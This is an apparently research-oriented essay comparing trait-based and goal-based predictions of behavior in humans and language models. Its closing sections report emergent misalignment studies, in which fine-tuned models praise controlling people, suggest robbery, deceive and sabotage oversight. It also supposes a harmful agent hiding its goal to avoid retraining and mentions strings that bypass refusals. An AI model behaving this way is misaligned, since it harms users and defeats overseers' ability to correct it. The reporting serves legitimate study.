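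Two other teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found no effect of training length using Tricomi's method. But in both the short and the long training groups, most participants had not reduced their responses to the snack they were meant to be tired of. Both teams concluded that one day of practice on the task is enough to create a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack. They may have planned to eat it later, or thought that collecting more snacks counted as doing well. The snack's average rating fell after the meal, but it could have fallen a long way even if some people still wanted the snack. To test this explanation, they replaced the snacks with money and then turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Among 107 participants, three days of practice again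 produced no more habit than one day, but this time most people in both groups stopped responding for the outcome that would cost them money. Those who carried on tended to be people for whom the devaluation had not worked well, and some had misunderstood the instructions. A new analysis of Pool's and Gera's data found the same connection between weak devaluation and continued responding.

This is good evidence against habits that form in a day. It also shows why experimenters have to check separately that the outcome has lost its value for the individual being tested. Unless it has, behavior that persists after devaluation does not count against a goal.

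People do act from habit in some experiments. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to studies in which participants fell back on old responses when they had to answer very quickly, but adjusted to the new situation when they had more time. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game that people played in their daily lives, in which longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. More engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after about an hour, but the experimenters had to exclude around half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another. People in these studies act from habit when they are rushed or paying little attention, and pursue the outcome when they have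 time to think. An observer who watches them under only one of these conditions will mispredict how they act under the other.

### Giving actions new effects

Economists have a general reason to expect goals to outlast rules when circumstances change. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized predicting the effects of a new government policy from statistical regularities in past behavior, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Those regularities reflect what people found worthwhile under the old policy. A new policy changes what is worthwhile, so people act differently and the regularities break down. For example, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, but a government that permanently raised inflation to create jobs would be disappointed, because workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly.

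For a smaller example, suppose a household drinks one pack of coffee a week. The local shop halves the price every fourth week, so the household buys four packs that week and none in the other three. The rule "buys four packs when the price is low" predicts its purchases perfectly. If the shop then makes the low price permanent, the rule predicts sixteen packs every four weeks. The goal "wants a steady supply of coffee at the lowest cost" predicts four, which is surely closer to what will happen.

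The goal predicts better here because the household's rule was only a by-product of its planning. Some rules are not by-products of planning. A customer who boycotts a coffee company on principle will refuse its coffee at both the old price and the new one, and an observer may never find a price at which she gives in. The Lucas critique is an argument for describing whatever stays the same when circumstances change, which is the household's preference for cheap coffee and the boycotter's refusal. The critique also assumes that people notice the change, and a household that never looks at price tags may keep filling its cupboard for a while.

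Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object to scoring goals by how briefly they summarize behavior, as Orseau and colleagues do, because such a score uses only what a system actually does, so it can classify the rock as an agent whose goal is to stop the water.

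The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can aim left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it aimed with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it aims left, the probability is 0.30.

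If the floor is now made so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side opposite to its aim three times out of four, aiming right gets the cheese with probability 0.30 and aiming left with probability 0.70. Given enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants the cheese should start to aim left, away from the cheese, while one that simply heads for the smell of cheese will keep aiming right. On a normal floor, no number of trials could have separated these two descriptions.

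A further experiment can show whether the mouse values its position for its own sake. The experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese then has no reason to adjust its aim when the ice changes, while one that likes being on the right will keep adjusting. More generally, the experimenter makes the consequences the same whether or not the agent gets a particular thing, and sees whether the agent still pursues it.

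The same procedure helps with the honest assistant. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem implies that an assistant that cares only about its listeners' beliefs can look at least as devoted to giving true answers as an honest one. To distinguish them, the observer can keep the answer from affecting beliefs, for example by convincing the assistant that a program will delete it before anyone reads it. A minimizer of false beliefs then has no reason to prefer a true answer to a false one, but an honest assistant still gives a true one. If the goal description assigns a true answer a probability of 0.5 here and the rule assigns it 0.99, each true answer favors the rule by about one bit. Seven such answers provide as much evidence as one refusal to tell a useful lie, but the observer doesn't have to create a situation in which lying is useful.

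Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI policies the same way. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally doesn't change once training stops. The result therefore depends on whether the observer counts the training process as part of the system. A policy that can take in information about the effects of its actions is harder to classify, since it may adapt without further training.

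Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies an agent's decisions and goals, but the proof assumes that the agent knows about each change and responds in the best possible way. A mouse that keeps aiming right after the ice changes may still want the cheese but not understand the change.

### Different wants or bad planning

That mouse could also understand the ice perfectly and want to avoid the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They split an agent into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and wants to recover both parts. For any policy and any reward function,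 some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

This remains true even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments would reveal its preferences, except for differences that don't affect its choices, but more environments might not help if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways.

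The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails because several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.
- The agent values doing exactly what it does at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is close to the utility function of ones and zeros.
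- The agent disvalues doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations takes only a few more bits to state than the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because anyone who has the planner and the reward can work out the policy from them. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, since it must also specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the influence seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of their behavior would have to say how much of each price was error. Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim that sensible explanations are longer a conjecture, and support it by pointing to how complex human biases are and how much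 people disagree about what is rational.

Their other result, which does not depend on the conjecture, is that simplicity cannot separate a person's preferences from their exact opposite. Reversing both halves of any sensible explanation gives an agent that wants the opposite of what it seemed to want, with a planner that does the opposite of what would achieve that opposite goal. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is unchanged, and the description is only slightly longer in any reasonable language.

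An observer who only wants to predict the policy can use any explanation that implies it. Choosing the right explanation matters for helping the agent, because some of the reward functions that fit make almost any kind of help harmful. It also matters for predicting what happens when the agent's planning improves. Suppose the experimenter could teach the mouse how the ice works. If the mouse wanted the cheese all along, it will now aim left. If it was avoiding the cheese and had nothing to learn, it will keep aiming right. Teaching therefore separates these two explanations, but it does not rule out the full reversal, because a mouse that wants to avoid the cheese and always does the opposite of what would achieve this will also aim left.

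Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and which errors they are likely to make, and argue that nobody could learn these assumptions from behavior alone. The devaluation experiments depend on such assumptions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues could treat continued pressing as a failure to pursue a goal only because they assumed, before they saw the data, that students do not want to lose money. That assumption is hard to doubt. An observer of the honest assistant needs similar assumptions about its beliefs and its competence.

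Trait descriptions have only part of this problem. We can predict the mouse's behavior from "keeps aiming right" without judging whether the mouse is making a mistake. Applying a rule about lying still takes some judgment of this kind, because the rule refers to what the assistant believes.

### Starting from rival hypotheses

In 2026 some AI researchers proposed a science of model motivations to address the question that the 1,000 ordinary cases leave unsettled. They assume that several accounts of what drives a language model can fit its familiar behavior equally well, so they want two further kinds of evidence to separate those accounts. The first is the model's internal activity, which may differ between models that behave alike. The second is how the model behaves under interventions designed so that the rival accounts predict different behavior.

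They are less interested in a list of traits than in which motives give way to which. For the honest assistant, an observer could test this by varying how many lies a single lie would prevent, from one to a thousand, in cases where the assistant is confident that its lie would work. "Does not assert falsehoods" predicts a refusal every time. "Minimizes the number of false beliefs" predicts a lie whenever it would prevent at least two others, if each lie produces one false belief. "Honest unless a lot is at stake" predicts refusals up to some number and lies beyond it. With small numbers, this last description predicts the same behavior as the strict rule, so the extreme cases provide most of the information.

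Some observed behavior will not reflect any motive. Certain meaningless strings of characters can make a language model produce text it would otherwise refuse to write, and a falsehood the assistant produced this way would be weak evidence about whether it is honest. The proposal's supporters consider separating such accidents from stable motives one of the main unsolved problems. The method for separating them, like the descriptions themselves, has to be chosen before the test begins.

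## Which description better predicts people in new situations?

Psychologists have mostly tried to predict people's behavior from their traits, and economists from what people want. Both have checked their predictions against what people did, sometimes in situations that were new to everyone involved.

### Children with a chance to cheat

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested whether a child who is honest in one setting is also honest in others. They gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when no one seemed to be watching. In one test, children graded their own papers without knowing that the researchers had already copied them. In another, they were asked to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which hardly anyone can do well without peeking. Some children reported their own results in athletic contests,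 and some handled puzzles containing coins they could pocket.

Hartshorne and May published the results in *Studies in Deceit* in 1928. The average correlation between a child's honesty on one kind of test and on another was about 0.23, where 0 means that one result doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. The correlations were higher between similar tests. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

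A correlation of 0.23 doesn't help much with a single prediction. Suppose half the children cheat on each of two tests. Of those who cheated on the first test, 61.5% will cheat on the second, and so will 38.5% of those who did not. Knowing the first result lowers the average log loss by only about 0.027 nats per prediction. It would take about 100 such predictions for the evidence to favor using the first result over tossing a coin by 14 to 1.

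Theodore Newcomb also found low correlations for extraversion when he studied 51 boys across 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s. Walter Mischel reviewed decades of this research in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, and reported that single behaviors in different situations usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. Mischel (2009) recalled that disappointed researchers kept blaming their own tests and efforts, and that nobody questioned the theory behind them. He faced the same problem when he helped select the first Peace Corps volunteers.

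These results suggest that a broad trait word predicts little about what someone will do in a new situation, and less the more that situation differs from those on record. But a correlation measures how well one result predicts *differences between people*, while a description of one person needs to predict what that person will do. Suppose 95% of people refuse to lie in each of two settings, and the few lies in one setting are unrelated to those in the other. The correlation is zero, yet "does not lie" correctly predicts what 95% of people do in each setting. Mischel's figures are evidence against using traits to tell people apart on the basis of one act, but they don't show that a trait never predicts what someone will do.

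### Averaging over many occasions

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, much as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows. In four studies, he averaged measures of people's behavior and feelings over more and more occasions, and the averages became highly stable even where single measurements had shown almost no stability.

A standard formula shows why. If any two of a person's acts have correlation r, then the average of n acts and the average of n other acts have correlation

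nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The correlation between the average of n acts and *one* new act is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r).

The table gives both for Hartshorne and May's 0.23.

| Acts already observed | Correlation with the average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Epstein and Mischel were therefore both right, but about different predictions. With 25 acts on record, an observer can predict well which children will be more honest over the next 25. But however many acts the observer records, the correlation with the next single act cannot exceed 0.48, the square root of 0.23.

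In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) found the same pattern in daily life. Their 42 participants each reported how they felt on about 84 randomly chosen occasions, for a total of 3,512 reports. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. People who were consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be consistent across others, so a trait may describe some people well and others badly.

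The formula assumes that the new acts come from the same mix of situations as the old ones. A girl's average over 25 schoolroom tests predicts her average over the next 25, but it is less useful for predicting how she will fill in a tax return twenty years later. An observer who expects a very different mix of situations can't make up for the difference by recording more acts from the old mix.

### If teased, then aggressive

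Averaging treats differences in a person's behavior between situations as noise, although they may be part of what makes the person distinctive. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright tested this in a study published in 1994. At a six-week summer camp for children with behavior problems, observers followed 84 children for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded what each child did when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

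Almost every child is more aggressive after teasing than after praise. The researchers removed this shared effect by comparing each child with the average child in the same situation, and these differences across situations formed the child's profile. Two boys might be equally aggressive overall, but one lashes out when adults warn him and the other when children try to make friends. The researchers then divided the occasions into two sets and calculated a profile for each child from each set. The correlation between a child's two profiles averaged nearly 0.5 for verbal aggression, but only about 0.2 for some other behaviors.

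These profiles are dispositional descriptions with conditions attached, such as "if an adult warns him, he becomes aggressive". They can predict a single act better than an average does if they list the situation. Otherwise, the observer has to decide which listed situation the new one resembles. If the boy takes a warning as a humiliation, he may also lash out when a coach corrects him in front of his team, but if he just dislikes adults interrupting him, he may accept that correction calmly during a break.

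Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, proposed that the stable part of personality is the way a person's interpretations, expectations, feelings and goals are organized. Behavior can then vary between situations without the personality changing. But an observer who wants to predict from someone's past behavior how they will act in a new situation needs to know something about what that person believes and wants.

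### A railway nobody had ridden

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building a new rail system, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), and planners needed to know how many commuters would use it. Nobody had a habit of taking the train yet, so the planners could not predict this directly from recorded habits.

The economist Daniel McFadden assumed that each commuter would choose the way of traveling with the highest utility. Part of the utility depends on things a researcher can measure, such as the fare, the wait and the number of blocks to the stop. The rest varies from person to person and looks random to the researcher. If V is the measurable part and the random part has a suitable distribution, the probability of choosing an option is exp(V) for that option divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options. MacDermott and colleagues use the same form for an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly.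 McFadden's team used commuters' existing trips by car and bus to estimate how much they cared about each feature. With those estimates, the team could also calculate the probability of choosing a new option if they knew its price and timetable.

Suppose V is −0.05 for each minute of travel and −0.3 for each dollar. A 30-minute drive that costs $3 has a V of −2.4, and a 50-minute bus ride for $1 has −2.8, so the commuter drives with probability 0.60. If a 35-minute train for $1.50 opens, its V is −2.2, and the probabilities become 0.42 for the train, 0.35 for the car and 0.23 for the bus.

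The team surveyed commuters before BART opened and interviewed the same people again in 1975. McFadden's account in Access Magazine (2002) compares the forecast with the result.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | −0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | −2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | −1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | +4.1 |

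The official forecast was about 15% of work trips. BART's initial forecast of total ridership in 1975 was 258,500, about double the actual figure of 131,400.

This is impressive for an option that did not exist when the team collected its first data, but McFadden says that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. Their forecast for driving alone was four points too low, so the near-perfect figure for BART was partly luck. A known weakness of the formula is that the train in the example above takes the same proportion of riders from the car and the bus, although a train probably competes more with a bus. The BART forecast is also just one famous success. A comment in Access Magazine notes that few later forecasts for rail systems in other cities came close to the actual counts,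 even though McFadden's models were available by then. Planners may have preferred optimistic figures, in which case those failures don't tell us much about the models.

McFadden thinks such forecasts work because people learn rules that keep them from straying too far from their own interests, even though they misjudge costs and are less consistent than economic theory supposes. For example, a tourist who has learned not to trust the look of a map adds up the distances before choosing a route. McFadden concludes that models of self-interest are often approximately right even when nobody is consciously maximizing anything. Travelers' goals therefore predict which rules they will end up following.

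### Old gambles and new ones

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested many more predictions of this kind. They collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 papers. Each person had stated the sure amount of money they considered just as good as a particular gamble. For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. They fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another group's answers.

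One of the economic models was expected utility with a single adjustable number for how much a person dislikes risk. Another was cumulative prospect theory, which also lets people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. In place of the probability p of the larger prize, this model uses the weight

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If γ is 0.6 and δ is 0.8, a person treats a 5% chance as about 12% and a 95% chance as about 82%. This person would overpay for a lottery ticket and also overpay to get rid of a small risk.

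The two competing methods, which the researchers call black boxes, were machine-learning algorithms that make no assumptions about preferences. One of them, a random forest, sorts gambles into many small classes by their prizes and probabilities and predicts a value for each class.

On people from the same group, both black boxes predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

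The order reversed when the models had to make predictions about a different group. Andrews and colleagues divided each error by the smallest error any of their models could achieve when fitted directly to the new group, so the best possible score is about 1. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both did very well on some pairs of groups, but the random forest's bad results were much worse.

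The black boxes' trouble seems to have come mainly from new gambles, not from having learned quirks of the people they trained on. One of the 14 papers tested people in 30 countries on almost exactly the same 27 gambles, and among these groups the errors of all the methods were nearly indistinguishable. The black boxes did especially badly after training on groups in which every gamble had the same two prizes. By a simple summary of the results, the random forest's error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory in those cases, compared with 1.4 times in the rest.

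In a small example from Andrews and colleagues, somebody values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. From that one answer, a model must predict the value of a gamble that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise. Expected utility, fitted to the first answer, predicts a little under $11. A decision tree predicts $3, because that is the only answer in its training data.

This comparison tested goals against a random forest rather than a trait, so it doesn't show that goals transfer better than traits. A random forest is a long record of reactions, whereas "cautious" is a short description. Suppose we translate "cautious" as "values any gamble at 60% of its average payoff". This fits the first answer exactly, since 60% of the $5 average is $3. For the new gamble it predicts $6.60, which is better than the tree's $3 but still absurd, because the gamble never pays less than $10. The rule needs an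 extra clause to prevent this, but the utility function doesn't, because someone who prefers more money to less wouldn't accept $6.60 in place of at least $10.

The goal description therefore has an advantage with unfamiliar options, because it implies constraints that would have to be added one by one to a list of tendencies. But the economic model that came closest to the black boxes within a group was prospect theory, in which people have a goal and also a standing tendency to misjudge probabilities. The new situations were also fairly similar to the old ones. Every gamble had two prizes with known probabilities, and the guarantees for the error ranges assume that new groups resemble a random draw from the same source as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues note that the periods before and after a new policy are unlikely to meet this condition.

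### Paying people to lie

Economists have also studied honesty by having people roll a die in private and report the number, which determines how much money they earn. No one can tell whether a particular report is true, but researchers know how often each number should come up, so they can estimate how much lying there is in a group.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 429 versions of this experiment in 90 papers, some using coins instead of dice. The data cover more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If a die pays its number in dollars, honest people earn $3.50 on average and people who always claim a six earn $6. Giving up three-quarters of the difference means earning about $4.13.

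This result is bad for "maximizes money" and fairly good for "does not lie", but a defender of the goal can assume that people make errors in pursuing it. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced the method in a 2013 experiment that paid zero to five Swiss francs, depending on the report. The last column of the table shows what people in that experiment would report if they wanted only money but made random errors in pursuing it. It uses McFadden's formula, with V equal to 0.35 for each franc, a value that fits the reports well.

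| Payoff claimed (francs) | If everyone were honest | Actual reports | Money maximizer with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% | 23.7% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 33.7% |

Over 100 reports, the error-prone maximizer has a log loss of about 161 nats and "everyone is honest" has about 179, so the goal predicts clearly better. But Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also ran the experiment with triple the payoffs. An error-prone maximizer should then make fewer mistakes, since each one costs more, and 65% of people should claim the top amount. The pattern of reports barely changed. If it had stayed exactly the same, the maximizer would have predicted worse than "everyone is honest", because its loss would have risen to about 198 nats while the other stayed at 179.

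A defender might reply that people care about money only relative to the largest amount on offer. That would fit the evidence, but such people don't have a fixed utility function for money, and that function was supposed to carry over to new situations.

The maximizer did well in the first round because the results averaged over different kinds of people. Nobody has a reason to lie to earn nothing, so the 6.4% who reported the zero payoff were presumably honest. An honest person has a one in six chance of rolling it, which implies that about 39% of participants were honest. A similar calculation suggests that around a fifth lied as much as they could. "Does not lie" describes the first group well, "maximizes money" describes the second well, and neither fits the people who lied to claim four francs when they could have claimed five.

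### The act and how it looks

Abeler and colleagues expressed many possible explanations of this behavior as utility functions, worked out where their predictions differ, and ran new experiments to distinguish between them. Changing what participants believed about other people's reports had little effect, which counts against the idea that people mainly copy what others do. Participants were less likely to exaggerate when the researchers could see the true outcome. The models consistent with the results combine a preference for being honest with a preference for looking honest.

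A simplified version has the form

U = money − c (if the report is a lie) − θ × Λ(report),

where c is what lying costs the person, Λ is the share of people making the same report who are lying, and θ is how much the person minds belonging to a suspicious group. Suppose a die pays its number in dollars and Ben rolls a two. For him, c is 1.5 and θ is 5. Half of all reported sixes are lies, a fifth of reported fives are, and nobody lies to claim a two.

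- Telling the truth is worth 2.
- Claiming a six is worth 6 − 1.5 − 2.5 = 2.
- Claiming a five is worth 5 − 1.5 − 1 = 2.5.

Ben claims a five, which explains why some people lie but don't claim a six. If c were 2.5, he would tell the truth. He would also tell the truth if the researcher could see his roll, because a lie would then certainly expose him and bring the full penalty of 5. If he didn't care about appearances, he would claim a six.

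Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy found further evidence for both parts in 2017. In the usual die game, higher payoffs did not lead to more lying. They then asked people to think of a number before rolling, and paid them for saying that the roll matched. Because the number was private, nobody could expose a lie, and lying increased with the payoff. Many people still passed up the money, which a concern about exposure can't explain.

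Looking honest is an outcome that consists of what other people believe, so a utility function over states of the world can include it. The function cannot include the cost c, because c depends on how Ben got his money. If two people go home with the same sum and the same reputation but only one of them lied, the liar is worse off by c. The surviving models therefore use the mathematics of maximizing, but they include a disposition against lying among the things people care about.

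This favors maximizing only if utility can depend on the agent's own acts, which would make every policy a case of maximizing. It doesn't favor a strict rule either, because Ben would break his rule if offered enough. The evidence indicates that the amount needed varies a lot between people and, for many of them, exceeds anything researchers have offered.

### Prediction without a description

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a language model, on transcripts from 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained more than ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, takes the instructions for a task and a person's choices so far, and gives probabilities for the next choice.

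Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had held out of its training. Its log loss was about 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. Centaur also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, added an option or used a kind of task that was not in its training data.

Centaur predicts people more accurately than most of the economic and psychological models it was compared with. It approximates the policy directly, without summarizing it as a list of traits or a utility function. An observer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have no reason to choose between traits and goals.

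The length of a description matters here. Saving 0.12 nats on each of ten million choices amounts to about 1.7 million bits. The extra training added roughly 100 million adjustable parameters to the original model, so even at one bit each they would take up far more space than they saved. Although a raw parameter count overstates how much information the parameters hold, and Centaur can also make predictions about tasks outside this data set, it is not a brief description of human behavior.

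Centaur's critics doubt that it captures human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people typically recall about seven digits, and it recalled as many as 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions.

 

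The accuracy figures also depend on showing Centaur a person's real earlier choices before each prediction. When Namazova and colleagues had it generate whole sequences of choices by itself, its behavior diverged from that of people. Someone who repeats their last choice is easy to predict one step at a time, whether they repeat it from habit or because it keeps working. Accurate one-step predictions therefore don't show what the person would do if the choice stopped working, which is what outcome devaluation tests.

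Centaur can still help compare short descriptions, because its accuracy shows how much of people's behavior is predictable. If a trait and a goal both predict choices with a loss of 0.56 nats per choice and Centaur's loss is 0.44, both descriptions omit some predictable part of the behavior. An observer can look for it in the cases where Centaur predicts better.

### Predicting a cashier

Which description predicts people better depends on what an observer wants to predict. Suppose a shop owner wants to know whether a cashier will return a $20 note that a customer drops this afternoon. Neither a broad trait nor a broad goal such as "wants money" predicts a single act like this well. A conditional profile will work better if the owner has seen the cashier in similar situations. So will knowing what the cashier believes and wants that afternoon, such as whether the cashier thinks anyone is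 watching.

The cashier's record over the past year is the best guide to how often her till will come up short over the next year. Traits predict averages well as long as the work stays much the same. Knowing her goal adds little in that case, since the incentives that shaped the old average will also shape the new one.

Suppose the owner starts to pay a commission on extended warranties. The cashier's record contains no warranties, and under the Lucas critique, the owner shouldn't assume that her old sales habits will carry over to the new scheme. "Wants to earn more" predicts that she will offer warranties more often, and McFadden's method could estimate how much more often. But the same description will mislead the owner about whether she will lie about what a warranty covers. The die experiments suggest that many people would refuse to lie, some would exaggerate a little, and a few would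 say whatever sells. To predict what the cashier will do, the owner needs to know how averse she is to lying, which can't be inferred from the size of the commission.

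## Which description better predicts language models in new situations?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and developers then train it to answer as an assistant. The same model can write as a doctor or a villain, so an observer can't assume that a trait or goal seen in one conversation will appear in the next. Researchers who study models' traits have often changed a model's training and observed what else changed in its behavior, while those who study goals have mostly asked models to choose between outcomes.

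### Insecure code and quick money

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary Python code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as by praising harming or controlling people. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

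They also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code and stayed harmless. The other learned from the same flawed code, but the users in its examples had asked for the flaws, say for a computer security class. It also stayed almost entirely harmless, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then tested each copy on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical. The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned,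 while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things.

Wang and colleagues also trained a different model by rewarding it for wrong answers, without showing it any examples to imitate. This still caused broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. They take this as a sign that training drew on something the model already contained.

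### A villain among the features

To find out what that was, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and strengthened each one to see how the model's behavior changed. Of the ten features that affected misalignment most, the strongest was one the researchers named "toxic persona", which responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

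Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open-weight models. Strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in models that had been behaving well. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

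The toxic persona feature has some predictive value of its own. Among the models Wang and colleagues compared, its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activity was already higher when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature therefore indicated that more bad data would lead to misalignment, though the model with 5% bad data might never have misbehaved.

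A model trained to cheat on coding problems gives better evidence. It scored 0% on the usual misalignment questions, yet the toxic persona feature was more active than before. In other tests, the model deceived people more and was more likely to sabotage oversight. The researchers had chosen the feature by studying models trained on bad advice and insecure code, so here it detected a kind of misbehavior it had not been selected for.

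However, "bad character" is too coarse a description to predict which bad behaviors a model will show. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors.

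### Did anyone expect it?

Anna Soligo and colleagues noted that experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment. The character explanation came after the result, and a simple calculation shows why it would have been hard to forecast the result with it.

Suppose the model treats each training example as evidence about what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. The table shows invented starting probabilities and how Bayes' rule changes them after one and two examples of flawed code.

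| Kind of assistant | Starting probability | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 97% | 1% | 39% | 1% |
| Careless | 2% | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 36% | 81% |

With these numbers, malice soon becomes the most probable explanation. But if the careless assistant adds a flaw 90% of the time and the malicious one only 30%, the probability of carelessness reaches 94% after two examples. A careless assistant might also give bad recipes, but it wouldn't want to rule the world. Nobody wrote down these probabilities before the experiment, so the character explanation could have fit either result.

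The calculation is more impressive for the control in which users ask for the flaws. All three kinds of assistant would supply requested flaws about equally often, so the examples give almost no evidence about character and the probabilities barely change. This matches the finding that the control model was harmless. Anyone who accepted the explanation after seeing only the first result could have predicted this one.

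The calculation fails if we take it too literally. It implies that after 6,000 examples the competent, honest assistant would have almost no probability left, yet most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still acceptable. Either malicious characters often answer normally, as many villains in fiction do, or fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

Researchers could also have tried an outcome-maximizing description, such as "brings about as much harm to people as it can". A capable agent with that goal would have good reason to hide it, because developers who noticed it would retrain the model. The fine-tuned models instead openly expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. GPT-4o sounded like a comically evil character when researchers strengthened the toxic persona feature. That is easier to predict from a villain's personality than from a plan to do harm. But no one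 has used the two descriptions to assign probabilities to the same answers and compared their scores.

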